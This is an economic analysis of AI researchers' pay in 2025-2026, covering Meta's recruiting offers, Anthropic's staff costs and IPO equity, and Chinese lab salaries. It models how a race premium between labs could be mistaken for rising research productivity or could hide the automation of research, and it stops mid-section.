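The best-known figure for Meta's offers to AI researchers is $100 million. 宁 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke publicly about Meta's offers and that Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said they were real. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined many different things. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟钧渤, 2026) reports that Meta's technology chief and some of the recruits also denied it.

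Both sides may be partly right. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites an unattributed report in Wired that $100 million was the total first-year pay in a longer deal. In *What Zuckerberg's New AI Team is Good At*, Palazzolo and Huang expected Meta's first two executives and 14 researchers to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. If the total was below $1 billion, the average for the 16 people was below $63 million, so they can't all have received $100 million.

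The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and could have reached $1.5 billion under certain conditions. He turned it down but joined Meta a few months later. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) notes that nobody disclosed the terms on which he joined. He left for Anthropic in September 2026, presumably forfeiting any pay that depended on staying for several years.

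Other companies responded in different ways. OpenAI let new employees keep their shares after a shorter time at the company and reportedly paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. According to The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*, OpenAI also complained of "exploding offers" that expired within hours. An Anthropic co-founder publicly refused to match Meta's pay. Apple made no counter-offer when Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw Apple's AI models, for a reported sum in the hundreds of millions. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane", and his company xAI hired more than a dozen of Meta's researchers and engineers.

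Meta's hiring spree was short, and by late August the company had paused some hiring. According to TechYes, Stone called the pause routine planning after a number of new people had joined.

### What people earned in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI published rough estimates of annual pay, from about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to more than $30 million for the best-paid people at frontier labs. The low figure comes from survey data and the high one from news reports, so all the doubts about Meta's offers also apply to the high figure.

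Anthropic's accounts give firmer figures. Its filing of November 2, 2026 shows staff costs of $1.7 billion for the third quarter, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The total covers salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and $1.1 billion in shares for all 5,300 employees, including those who do no research. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives the average as $106,920 per worker a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Without the shares, it would be about $450,000 a year.

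The bill leaves out a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports separately. Sacra says Anthropic had an operating margin of 15% before share-based pay and charitable contributions. Its actual loss implies that those two items came to about $3.1 billion. Subtracting the donation charge leaves $1.1 billion for share-based pay, which agrees with the other reports.

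Most figures for China come from recruiters, who may gain from making demand for researchers seem strong. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that core model builders with three to five years' experience routinely get at least 10 million yuan a year in cash and shares. Recruiters told the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that an offer below 20 million yuan would no longer tempt a senior researcher at DeepSeek. The table converts these sums at the exchange rate of early November 2026.

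| Group | Pay a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researchers | about $50,000 | Survey data, via Epoch AI |
| Senior researchers at Google DeepMind | $500,000 to $2m | Press reports, via 钟钧渤 |
| All employees at Anthropic | about $1.3m | Company accounts |
| All employees at OpenAI, shares only | about $1.5m | Press reports, via 钟钧渤 |
| Core model builders at leading Chinese labs | $1.5m or more | Recruiters |
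| Senior DeepSeek researchers considering a move | at least $3m | Recruiters |
| Best-paid researchers at frontier labs | over $30m | News reports, via Epoch AI |

### Who moved where

Meta's high pay didn't obviously make its research staff grow. 宁 describes Meta's hiring as the most expensive in the industry, but reports that the data firm People in AI counted 778 research scientists joining the company and 785 leaving in the year to August 2026, a net loss of seven.

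That is an imperfect test of the expensive hiring. *People in AI* estimates that the departures were about 19% of Meta's research scientists, which implies a total of roughly 4,100 scientists. The 14 researchers in the first group of recruits would be well under 1% of that total. Most of the 14 had also arrived before the year began, so they could affect the count only by leaving.

The count relies on LinkedIn profiles sorted by keyword, so comparisons between companies are rough. Fortune reported that another firm, Zeki, found that Meta hired three people for each one who left in 2025. Zeki counts advanced engineers as well as researchers and covers a different period, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

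According to both sources, Anthropic was doing much better. Zeki found that it hired 22 people for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. People in AI estimates that its research staff grew by about 150% in a year. Half of its researchers had been there for less than about ten months, mainly because it was hiring so fast.

新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money and not the mission. Recent recruits included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. We don't know what Anthropic paid him, or how much the money mattered to him.

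### The reasons buyers gave

The people making the offers have talked more about compute and talent than about the race. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the 50 to 70 best researchers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* similarly argues that a company spending tens of billions on data centres might as well spend a small percentage of that on the people who use them.

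Anthropic's accounts show why this could be enough by itself. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice. An engineer who made that compute 1% more useful would save about $50 million a quarter, so a $100 million package would pay for itself in six months, even if Anthropic had no rivals.

Mann gave a reason of this kind. 宁 reports that he called Meta's offers "quite cheap" compared with the value a company creates. That value might include better odds of beating rivals, but it doesn't have to. Chinese headhunters make the point about compute directly, saying that one excellent person can improve a training method enough to save a sum in the tens of millions.

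Other explanations attribute the high pay to individual ability. OpenAI said the huge offers were going to a "handful of terrifically talented researchers". Musk described xAI's pay as "hyper merit-based". Anthropic wrote in its filing that the density of talent matters more than the amount of it. If the best researchers are much better than the rest, these companies would pay them far more even without a race.

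Zuckerberg has also given a reason that depends on timing, but it was for Meta's spending on data centres, not its pay. In September 2025 he said on the Access podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be less risky than being too slow if superintelligence arrived early. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as warning that the company could lose to rivals unless AI automates its research, but that warning isn't about pay either.

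The race explanation for pay comes mainly from outsiders, such as Epoch AI and 宁. This is only weak evidence against it, because labs have reasons not to give it themselves. A manager who told researchers that they might decide a trillion-dollar race would encourage them to ask for more pay. A lab that admitted hiring people to keep them from a rival could also face legal trouble. According to 钟钧渤, a 2025 report by the US Federal Trade Commission said that some talent deals might be unfair competition.

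### Did the labs that were behind pay more?

Meta fits the idea that a lagging lab has to offer more to researchers who doubt its chances. It was behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2025 and made the largest reported offers. Anthropic didn't match them, yet it lost only two people to Meta while other labs lost dozens, according to its finance chief, Krishna Rao, as reported in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

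ChinaTechNews reports a similar case in China, where a major technology company offered triple salaries in late 2025 to core engineers at leading model start-ups. The start-ups had to raise pay to about 10 million yuan to keep them. If the company was behind the start-ups, as seems likely, its offers raised pay at the leading labs as well as at its own.

But other companies don't fit this pattern. OpenAI was ahead of Meta in 2025 and still offered its staff more in shares than its competitors did. Apple was behind in AI and let Pang leave. A race premium can explain Apple's decision if Apple wasn't trying to win the race. A smaller compute budget can also explain it, since Pang would have had less computing power to work with at Apple.

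Meta also had reasons to pay more that were unrelated to its position in the race. It could pay cash from its large advertising profits, while a start-up would have to raise that cash from investors. Its shares were also less likely to multiply in value, because the company was already worth more than $1 trillion. When Musk recruited from Meta, he told people that xAI's shares had more room to grow.

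The difference between Meta and Anthropic is consistent with a race premium, but equally consistent with a rich, mature company bidding against fast-growing ones. The Chinese example is slightly better evidence, because the bidder wanted people from the start-ups with the best models. But the bidder may have wanted them only because it thought those start-ups had hired the best engineers.

### Did ordinary researchers get raises too?

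Pay inside the frontier labs is high for almost everyone, not only for the stars who made headlines. A few stars couldn't raise Anthropic's average to $1.3 million by themselves unless they were paid extraordinary sums. If 50 people cost the company $30 million a year each, the other 5,250 would still cost it an average of about $1 million.

Most of the increase in pay since the mid-2010s seems to have come in shares. Anthropic's average staff cost is nearly four times DeepMind's $345,000, but without shares it is only about 30% higher, which is less than inflation over the period. The comparison is rough because the companies employ different kinds of staff in different countries.

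Pay per employee may even have fallen during 2026. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on staff in the first nine months, including $1.7 billion in the third quarter. That was only about 10% more than the first-half average of $1.55 billion a quarter. But its headcount grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If headcount grew at a steady rate, it was about 40% higher in the third quarter than on average in the first half, so the cost per person fell by about a fifth.

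This could be because the newest employees were more junior or worked in sales, or because a one-off share expense had inflated the earlier figures, so researchers' pay didn't necessarily fall. But the accounts show no sign that fiercer competition was pushing up pay throughout the company that summer.

Pay is much lower outside the labs. American postdocs still earn about $50,000, partly because research grants limit their pay. 钟钧渤 cites a report that puts median pay for AI leaders and top scientists in China at just over 130,000 yuan a month, or about $235,000 a year. That is far below the 10 million yuan paid to core model builders at the leading labs, though the median may leave out shares.

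The Chinese market has also split between top candidates and the rest. Two years ago, ByteDance's offer of more than 10 million yuan to Zhou Chang stood out, but recruiters now describe that sum as routine for people with a few years' experience at the best labs. ChinaTechNews reports that companies that once made offers to mid-tier applicants now want almost exclusively graduates of top universities who have finished major projects at leading labs.

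A race premium would produce this pattern, because people outside the frontier labs have little influence on which lab wins. Scarce chips would also produce it, because university researchers can't run the same experiments. The large average at Anthropic is harder to attribute to the race, because it includes thousands of people whose work doesn't make the next model arrive any sooner.

### How much came from rising share prices?

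Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its employees' share awards were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The per-worker amount equals about 34 years of the average staff cost in the accounts.

Employees' wealth would vary widely around the average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites a report that at least 400 early employees would have $100 million or more. Employees who weren't founders could sell only up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reported its results for 2026.

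Most of this wealth comes from the rise in the share price. About 1.8 billion of the 2.8 billion shares are options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price that averages $2.91. Companies normally set that price at the estimated value of a share on the day they grant the option. At a share price of $83, the options had gained about $142 billion, over 60% of the total value of the awards after subtracting what employees pay for their shares. The proportion that comes from the rise in price is probably higher, because the other awards must have gained value too.

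The share price also moved quickly. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Two days later the shares began trading at about $111. Nobody had got a raise, but the average employee's awards were worth almost $20 million more than at the middle of the expected range. That increase equaled more than 15 years of average staff cost.

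The increase isn't a race premium, though some of it may reflect investors' hopes that Anthropic will win the race. A recruiter who joined in 2022 gained as much per share as a researcher who joined on the same day, however little the recruiter affected the company's odds of winning. Anthropic also records a share award at its value when granted, so its accounts largely exclude the increase. That original value better indicates what the company thought the person was worth.

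Annual pay can be just as misleading. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of Amodei's 2025 pay was in shares. His total pay that year was less than Epoch AI's estimate for the best-paid researchers, but Fore estimates that each Anthropic co-founder's stake is worth about $19.9 billion.

OpenAI's employees have gained in a similar way. 宁 reports that more than 600 of them sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of roughly $11 million each, and that 75 sold the maximum of $30 million. When Anthropic let its employees sell shares in April 2026, many chose to keep theirs. They may have expected the company to win, or just the price to keep rising.

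Rising share prices can also push up rivals' offers. Anthropic's employees have been promised about a billion shares that they will get only if they stay long enough. At $83 a share, those were worth about $16 million per worker, so a rival would have to offer the average employee that much just to replace the shares they would lose by leaving.

Meta's offers in 2025 included compensation for shares that recruits gave up elsewhere. If someone gave up $60 million in OpenAI shares for a $100 million package, only $40 million would be a raise. Nobody has published how much of Meta's offers went on replacing shares, so even if a $100 million package were confirmed, we wouldn't know how much more Meta was willing to pay for the person.

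## How can a race premium pass for a rise in research productivity?

Even if every frontier lab published what it paid each researcher, we couldn't tell from the figures why it paid that much. For a lab in a race, the premium is Π × κ × p × (1 − p) × m. When the labs are level, p depends only on how many labs there are. We can then use the premium to calculate the product Π × κ × m, but not the separate values of the prize (Π), the decisiveness of a month's lead (κ) and the time a researcher saves (m).

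With Gan's value of κ, three level labs and a $1 trillion prize, a researcher who saves four hours is worth a premium of about $90 million. The premium doubles to $180 million if the researcher becomes better at research and saves eight hours, but it also doubles if the prize or κ doubles without anyone becoming better at research.

More data on pay wouldn't show how much time each researcher saves. If some values of κ and m fit the premium of every researcher at every lab, the fit would be equally good with κ doubled and the time that each researcher saves halved. Comparing two researchers' premiums might show that one saves twice as much time as the other, but not whether they save eight and four hours or eight and four minutes.

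### When everyone becomes more productive

The researcher who saved eight hours got a bigger premium because no one else improved. AI tools are more likely to help researchers at every lab, in which case the race premium might not rise at all.

This is easiest to see in a ratio-form contest, the kind Tullock used. A lab's chance of winning is (A × L)^d divided by the sum of the same quantity for all labs, where L is the number of staff, A is the amount of research each staff member does, and d is how decisive the contest is. If d is 1, a lab's chance is its share of all the research. A lab that does twice as much research as its only rival wins two times in three if d is 1, and four times in five if d is 2.

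If A is the same at every lab, it cancels out of the fraction, so doubling everyone's productivity doesn't change the odds.

Getting from the odds to pay takes some algebra that goes beyond the published contest models. A lab that adds 1% to its staff raises its chance of winning by 1% of d × p × (1 − p). If N level labs share S researchers equally, p is 1/N, and one researcher is a fraction N/S of a lab's staff. One more researcher is therefore worth

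Π × d × 1/N × (N − 1)/N × N/S = Π × d × (N − 1)/(N × S)

If the labs compete for a fixed number of researchers, pay settles at this level. A doesn't appear in the formula.

With a $1 trillion prize, a d of 1, three labs and 3,000 researchers, each researcher is paid $222 million over the whole race. Pay stays the same if everyone's productivity doubles, but it rises to $444 million if d doubles, even though nobody gets more research done.

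These sums are so large partly because a d of 1 makes the contest quite decisive. The labs would pay out two-thirds of the prize, or all of it if they also counted denial value. Gan's values correspond to a d of about 0.4, which gives roughly $90 million each.

Better tools can lower the premium in a contest that depends on the lead in months. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people would finish in 18 months, and one more person would speed it up by 0.1%, or about 13 hours. If everyone becomes twice as productive, the lab finishes in nine months and the extra person saves only about six and a half hours. If an hour's lead is worth the same as before, the premium halves. In the ratio-form contest, the premium stays the same because each hour counts for twice as much when the race is half as long.

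The fall is smaller in Gan's model, where a lab's compute grows during the takeoff. Gan's formulas imply that doubling research productivity would shorten the takeoff from 18 months to about 11, if labs kept half their compute on research. A researcher who added 0.1% would then save three hours instead of four, and the premium would fall by about a quarter.

Productivity cancels out only if every lab gets the same tools. If only one of the three labs becomes twice as productive and d is 1, its chance of winning rises to one half. One more researcher is then worth $250 million to that lab and $188 million to each of its rivals.

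Even without rivals, a lab would pay something for progress, and that part of pay doesn't cancel. Suppose it is $20 million per researcher and doubles when productivity does. Total pay then rises only 8%, from $242 million to $262 million, so anyone who used pay to measure productivity would miss most of the doubling.

### How a bigger prize can hide automation

AI can also do researchers' work. Suppose each of the three labs runs AI systems that do as much research as its 1,000 people. One more person then adds 0.05% to the lab's research instead of 0.1%, and the premium falls from $222 million to $111 million. But if the labs' managers meanwhile come to expect a $2 trillion prize, the premium returns to $222 million.

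| | Prize | d | Research per person | AI's share of research | Race premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 trillion | 1 | 1 | None | $222m |
| Better tools at every lab | $1 trillion | 1 | 2 | None | $222m |
| A more decisive race | $1 trillion | 2 | 1 | None | $444m |
| AI does half the research | $1 trillion | 1 | 1 | Half | $111m |
| AI does half, and the prize doubles | $2 trillion | 1 | 1 | Half | $222m |

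Someone who saw only that pay had stayed level might conclude that AI had changed nothing, even though it was doing half the research. The two changes could easily happen together, because AI that can do half of a lab's research might persuade managers that the prize is bigger than they thought.

Automation gets harder to hide as AI does more of the research. If AI did 90% of it, the premium would fall to about $22 million, and the prize would have to grow tenfold to restore it. Even then, the prize would be less than the tens of trillions of dollars a year that Epoch AI thinks the winner might gain.

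The number of researchers might not show the change either. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab's headcount could stay high or even rise during automation, as long as some part of the work, such as choosing the direction of research, still needs people. AI could therefore take over most of what a lab's researchers used to do while their number and pay stayed the same.

### Big gaps in pay from small gaps in ability

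The discussion so far has assumed that all researchers are equally good. In practice, some earn far more than others. Epoch AI argues that the higher earners may be only slightly better, with the large gap in pay explained by what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect.

The effect appears when one person's work can reach a big market and buyers can't make up for lower quality with greater quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 million to $70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other extremely popular singers earned between $5 million and $25 million. Fans who miss her concert can't make up for it by going to two of someone else's, so she could earn several times as much without being several times better. Truck drivers do one job at a time, so a slightly better driver can't take over the whole market. Pay at the 90th percentile is 4.2 times the median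 for actors and 1.4 times the median for truck drivers.

AI researchers meet both conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Labs also have too few chips to test every idea. In Epoch AI's example, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

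Mark Zuckerberg has described Meta's hiring in similar terms. The technology writer Siegler quotes him as wanting "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head".

None of this requires a race, but a race widens the pay gap. Suppose a lab has enough chips for one more researcher. One candidate would save it five hours. Many others would save it four hours and would take the job for $1 million. With Gan's values and a $1 trillion prize, an hour is worth about $23 million, so the lab would pay the better candidate up to about $24 million. If a second lab in the same position also bids, the better candidate gets close to that, nearly 24 times the pay of the others for saving 25% more time.

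If the prize then doubles, the better candidate can get $47 million while the others still earn $1 million. The pay gap almost doubles, although no one's research ability has changed. Chan and colleagues' measure based on the spread of salaries would give a false alarm here. Compute budgets, which they also suggest as a proxy for performance, could mislead in the same way, since a lab would presumably give the most chips to the people it paid the most to hire.

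A lab that hoped to simulate its best researchers would also overestimate their productivity if it judged them by pay. It would expect one copy of the $24 million researcher to do the work of 24 copies of a $1 million researcher, but in the example that copy would do the work of only 1.25.

Making thousands of copies might not help much either. Epoch AI discusses a model by Cunningham and Shetty in which researchers search independently for a limited number of ideas, like people picking apples from the same tree. Each extra researcher of the same quality is worth much less than the one before, because the others have already found most of the ideas they would find.

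Epoch AI doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely much on the idea that top researchers are vastly better than others. That seems right, since most of them expect AI to surpass every human researcher, and the gaps between human researchers would then matter less.

Some of the pay gap could still reflect real differences in how much researchers contribute. Top researchers often manage teams and know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run. Small advantages can also add up to a large one. If skills multiply, someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five skills would be 7.6 times as good overall. Epoch AI expects the best researchers' advantage to grow as they direct large numbers of AI agents, and this difference in productivity would widen the pay gap. But Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure how good a researcher is, so nobody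 can check how much of the gap reflects productivity.

### Estimates that rely on pay

Economists have also used pay to study whether a shortage of chips could stop an intelligence explosion, since even a huge number of AI researchers might have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and compute can replace each other.

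They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a lab's compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips fairly easily, such as by designing better experiments, and an explosion driven by software alone is at least plausible. If σ is below 1, the extra AI researchers soon run short of compute and progress slows.

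Suppose pay rises fourfold relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using four times as much compute per researcher. The estimate of σ is then 1. But if half of the new pay is denial value, paid to keep researchers away from rivals and not for research, the price of research work has only doubled relative to compute. Labs have quadrupled compute per researcher in response to that doubling, so the true σ is 2, because 4 is 2 squared.

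When denial value grows as a share of researchers' pay, the estimate makes compute look harder to replace with researchers than it is. This error doesn't arise if denial value stays a constant share of pay, or if it raises the price of chips by the same proportion. The rest of the race premium doesn't cause it either. A lab in a race values progress more whether it comes from people or from chips, so its choice between them still depends on how much progress each adds per dollar.

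Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One estimate used the amount of research compute. The other used the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its biggest models, since those experiments need more compute as models grow.

| | σ using compute | σ using large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
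| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the model doesn't allow negative values. Researchers and compute are therefore easy to swap according to one method and almost impossible to swap according to the other. Denial value can't explain the disagreement, because both methods use the same pay figures.

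The race premium probably had little effect on either estimate. The data end before Meta's 2025 offers, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, which would miss special deals for a few top researchers. The premium is more likely to distort the results if someone repeats the study with pay from 2025 and 2026. Bigger problems with the study are that it has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and that it assumes every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

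Whitfill and Wu worried about an error in the other direction. If researchers become more productive, a lab may both pay them more and give them more compute, and it would then look as though the lab was replacing expensive people with cheap chips. To avoid this, they used local wages for skilled workers to predict what each lab had to pay. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 for compute and 0.13 for large experiments. But this method might not remove denial value if labs in expensive places like San Francisco also face the most rivals bidding for their staff.

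A year later, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It described their earlier findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cites those findings for the possibility that a lack of compute for experiments could hold back AI progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also use spending to work out what each input adds. If a lab spends its research money as efficiently as possible, and staff take up 40% of it, then 1% more staff should produce about 0.4% more research. Denial value invalidates this calculation too, because some of the money spent on staff isn't buying research.

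The error could hide an approaching takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a capability index made labs' research at least 15% more productive. One way to estimate this productivity gain is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3.

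Suppose a lab spends 40% of its research budget on running AI researchers, 40% on staff and 20% on experiments. With a multiplier of 0.3, each point on the index makes research 12% more productive, which is below the 15% threshold. But if half of staff pay is denial value, only 80% of the budget buys research, and running AI researchers makes up half of that. The gain per point is then 15%, which meets the threshold.

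No lab has published the figures needed to do this calculation with real data. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the gain since coding agents appeared at 9%. They base this on what Anthropic's staff said about how much AI speeds up their work, so a race premium doesn't affect the estimate. They also note that even if a lab spends its money imperfectly, its spending still shows how much it believes each input adds. If a lab overrated its star researchers, its spending would make human work look more important than it was.

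### Paying people to use chips better

Even without rivals, a large compute bill can justify very high pay, as Anthropic's accounts showed. If a lab's spending on research compute grows from $1 billion to $10 billion, a researcher who makes that compute 1% more efficient saves $100 million instead of $10 million, even though the researcher's skill is the same and the time saved is roughly the same. In Gan's model, 1% more research compute brings the end of the takeoff forward by about 1.7 days.

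According to The Information, Zuckerberg has pointed out that researchers' pay is small next to Meta's spending on data centres. That shows Meta could afford its offers, but not that they were worth making. The spending on data centres justifies higher pay only if the researchers make the data centres more useful.

He also implied that Meta could give each researcher more compute than its rivals could. This might make someone more productive at Meta than at OpenAI, because they could test more of their ideas. Meta's high pay would then reflect a real difference in productivity, but one caused by more chips rather than by AI doing any of the research.

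The price of chips can also limit the race premium. With Gan's values and a $1 trillion prize, saving 1.7 days improves a lab's odds of winning by enough to be worth more than $900 million. But a lab that can buy 1% more research compute for $100 million has no reason to pay much more than that to someone who only makes its chips 1% more efficient. If there are no more chips to buy, the limit disappears and the same person could be worth nine times as much. A chip shortage could therefore be mistaken for a fiercer race or a leap in productivity.

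### When automation itself makes the race fiercer

One cause of high pay can also lead to another. A lab that expects a close race buys more chips, which makes its researchers more productive. Automation can make leads more decisive by widening the gap in progress between labs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerates, even fairly small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in what their AI can do.

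Both effects would also happen at about the same time. In Gan's takeoff, research with the same amount of compute becomes ten times as fast. If leads became more decisive over the same months, pay would show a single steep rise, with no obvious way to tell how much of it came from each effect.

There may not even be a correct way to divide it. Gan has this problem when explaining why racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% if they all agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly. The chance is higher both because the labs want to win the prize and because each bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Without the contest for the prize, the chance falls to 12%, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the difference. But if each lab had to bear all the danger it added, the chance would fall to 33% even with the contest. The contest then seems to explain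 only the drop from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the difference.

The same thing happens with pay. In the invented example at the start, better tools and a race together raised the most a lab would pay for a year's work from $2 million to $8 million. If the better tools come first, they add $2 million and the race adds $4 million, or two-thirds of the increase. If the race comes first, it adds only $2 million, or a third of the increase, and the tools add $4 million.

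If the better tools convinced the lab's managers that a day's lead could decide the race, then automation caused the whole $6 million increase. But it would have added only $2 million if the managers had still believed that small leads didn't matter.

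## What observations would tell the two apart?

Pay at the frontier labs can triple because the race has intensified or because researchers have become more productive. The two explanations make different predictions about who else gets a raise, when the raises come and how long the labs promise to maintain the higher pay.

| Observation | If the race became fiercer | If researchers became more productive | Main weakness |
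|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the same skills outside the race | Lags behind pay at the labs | Rises too, if people have the same tools | Labs bid up outside pay and have more chips |
| Payments for not working | Cover more people, for longer | May cover a shorter time, as secrets go stale sooner | Outsiders rarely see the contracts |
| Pay when a lab catches up with a rival | Rises at both labs | Rises only where the tools improved | The rival's staff also get a better outside offer |
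| Pay when a lab falls out of contention | Falls for steady work, less for long shots | Changes only if the lab loses tools or chips | A failing lab often loses both |
| Pay when a lab gains a secure lead | Falls at every lab | Stays high | Automation may cut pay at the same time |
| Chip and power prices | Rise along with pay | May rise more or less than pay | Customers' demand raises them too |
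| Contract length | Pay runs until someone wins | Pay runs until AI can do the job | People may expect both in the same year |

### Pay for the same skills elsewhere

A machine-learning researcher at a drug company can use many of the same AI tools as one at OpenAI, but has almost no influence on which lab wins the race. If the tools raised pay at OpenAI, they should have raised pay for the drug company's researcher too.

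Suppose pay triples at frontier labs and rises by a factor of 1.5 for similar researchers elsewhere who use the same tools. The outside raise is an estimate of how much the tools alone would have raised lab pay. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives a race factor of 2, so the race has doubled what the labs pay for the same work. If a lab researcher's pay went from $1 million to $3 million, $500,000 of the raise would be due to the tools and the other $1.5 million to the race.

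This estimate is too low if the labs' hiring has pushed up pay elsewhere. The drug company may have given its researcher a raise only to stop a lab from hiring them, just as computer makers in the 1980s had to match the wages of engineers on federal contracts. If outside pay would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without the labs' hiring, the race factor is 3 divided by 1.2, or 2.5.

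The estimate is too high if lab researchers got more out of the same tools because they had more chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research depends about equally on people and on compute for experiments. In such a model, giving every researcher four times as much compute doubles what one more researcher adds. If the labs had quadrupled compute per researcher while outside researchers got no extra chips, tools and chips together would explain the whole threefold rise, and the race factor would be 1.

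That is plausible. Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that compute is growing about threefold a year (Kwa 2026). But the labs have also been hiring quickly, so compute per researcher has grown more slowly.

The table shows how more modest errors would change the answer.

| | Rise in lab pay | Rise expected without a race | Race factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 3 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 |
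| Labs' hiring raised outside pay by a quarter | 3 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 |
| Extra chips made lab researchers a third more productive | 3 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 |
| Both | 3 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 |

In the last row the errors nearly cancel, but only because of the numbers chosen.

A different comparison group can reduce one error while making the other worse. Researchers at self-driving car companies have plenty of chips, but the labs want to hire them. University researchers in fields the labs ignore are less affected by the labs' bidding, but they have few chips, and grants limit what they can earn. Trading firms are also a flawed comparison because they are in a race of their own.

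The calculation also assumes that there was no race premium at the start. Suppose half of the original $1 million was already premium, and that the premium doesn't grow when every lab gets the same tools, as in a ratio-form contest. The tools would then have raised only the ordinary half, to $750,000. The other $2.25 million of the final $3 million would be premium, so the race would explain three-quarters of the new pay rather than the half that the simple division gives.

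### Paying people to stay away

A lab that pays for garden leave probably worries about its rivals, but a rise in these payments wouldn't prove the race had become fiercer. If better tools let the same researcher save a rival twice as much time, keeping that researcher at home is worth twice as much, even if each month of lead is worth no more than before.

The length of garden leave may be more informative than its cost, since people on leave usually keep their normal salary. If AI doubles the speed of research, a researcher's knowledge of a lab's plans goes out of date in about half the time, so six months of leave might protect the lab as well as a year used to. If small leads matter more, the lab has a reason to keep people away for longer and to include more junior staff. Longer leave when research is faster would therefore suggest a fiercer race.

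It would also help to know which departing researchers the lab exempts from leave. A lab that worried only about its odds in the race would enforce the full year of leave for someone going to a close rival and might waive it for someone going to a university. But any company with trade secrets might do the same, and a change in British law could shorten everyone's leave for reasons unrelated to AI.

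### When the labs change places

A model release can put a different lab ahead in a day, but a researcher's abilities hardly change in that time. If pay offers jump just after such a release, the race is a plausible cause.

If Lab B catches up with Lab A by releasing an equally good model, the race premium should rise at both labs. A's offers are the better test because A's tools haven't changed, so better tools can't easily explain a rise in what it pays for the same kind of researcher. B's researchers can use the new model in their own work, so B may be offering more because they have become more productive.

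Bargaining could still raise pay at A. A's staff might now see B as a good place to work, so A would have to pay more to keep them even if it thought small leads were worthless. Looking at offers to people who have no interest in joining B would avoid this problem, but those people are hard to identify.

When a lab falls too far behind to win the race, the race premium should shrink much more for people who offer steady progress than for those who might find a new approach. So if a lab stopped bidding for good engineers but kept bidding for unusual scientists, that would fit the race explanation. Running out of money for chips could also explain it, because engineers who make training more efficient are worth less when there is less training to do.

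The two explanations differ most in what they predict if one lab gains a secure lead. The race premium should collapse at every lab, including the leader, while researchers who had become more productive would still be worth paying well. However, a lab might gain such a lead by automating its research, which could also make its human researchers less valuable. If only the labs cut pay, the end of the race is the better explanation. If drug companies and car makers in the comparison group cut it too, AI has probably started to replace researchers, unless those companies had been paying well only because the labs were bidding for the same people.

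### Chip and power prices

If the supply of researchers and chips is hard to increase, a race that doubles the value of research should double both researchers' pay and the price of chips.

But better tools can also raise pay and chip prices together. In the simple model where people and compute matter equally, tools that make each researcher four times as effective double the amount of research. They also double what one more researcher or one more chip adds, which raises both pay and chip prices.

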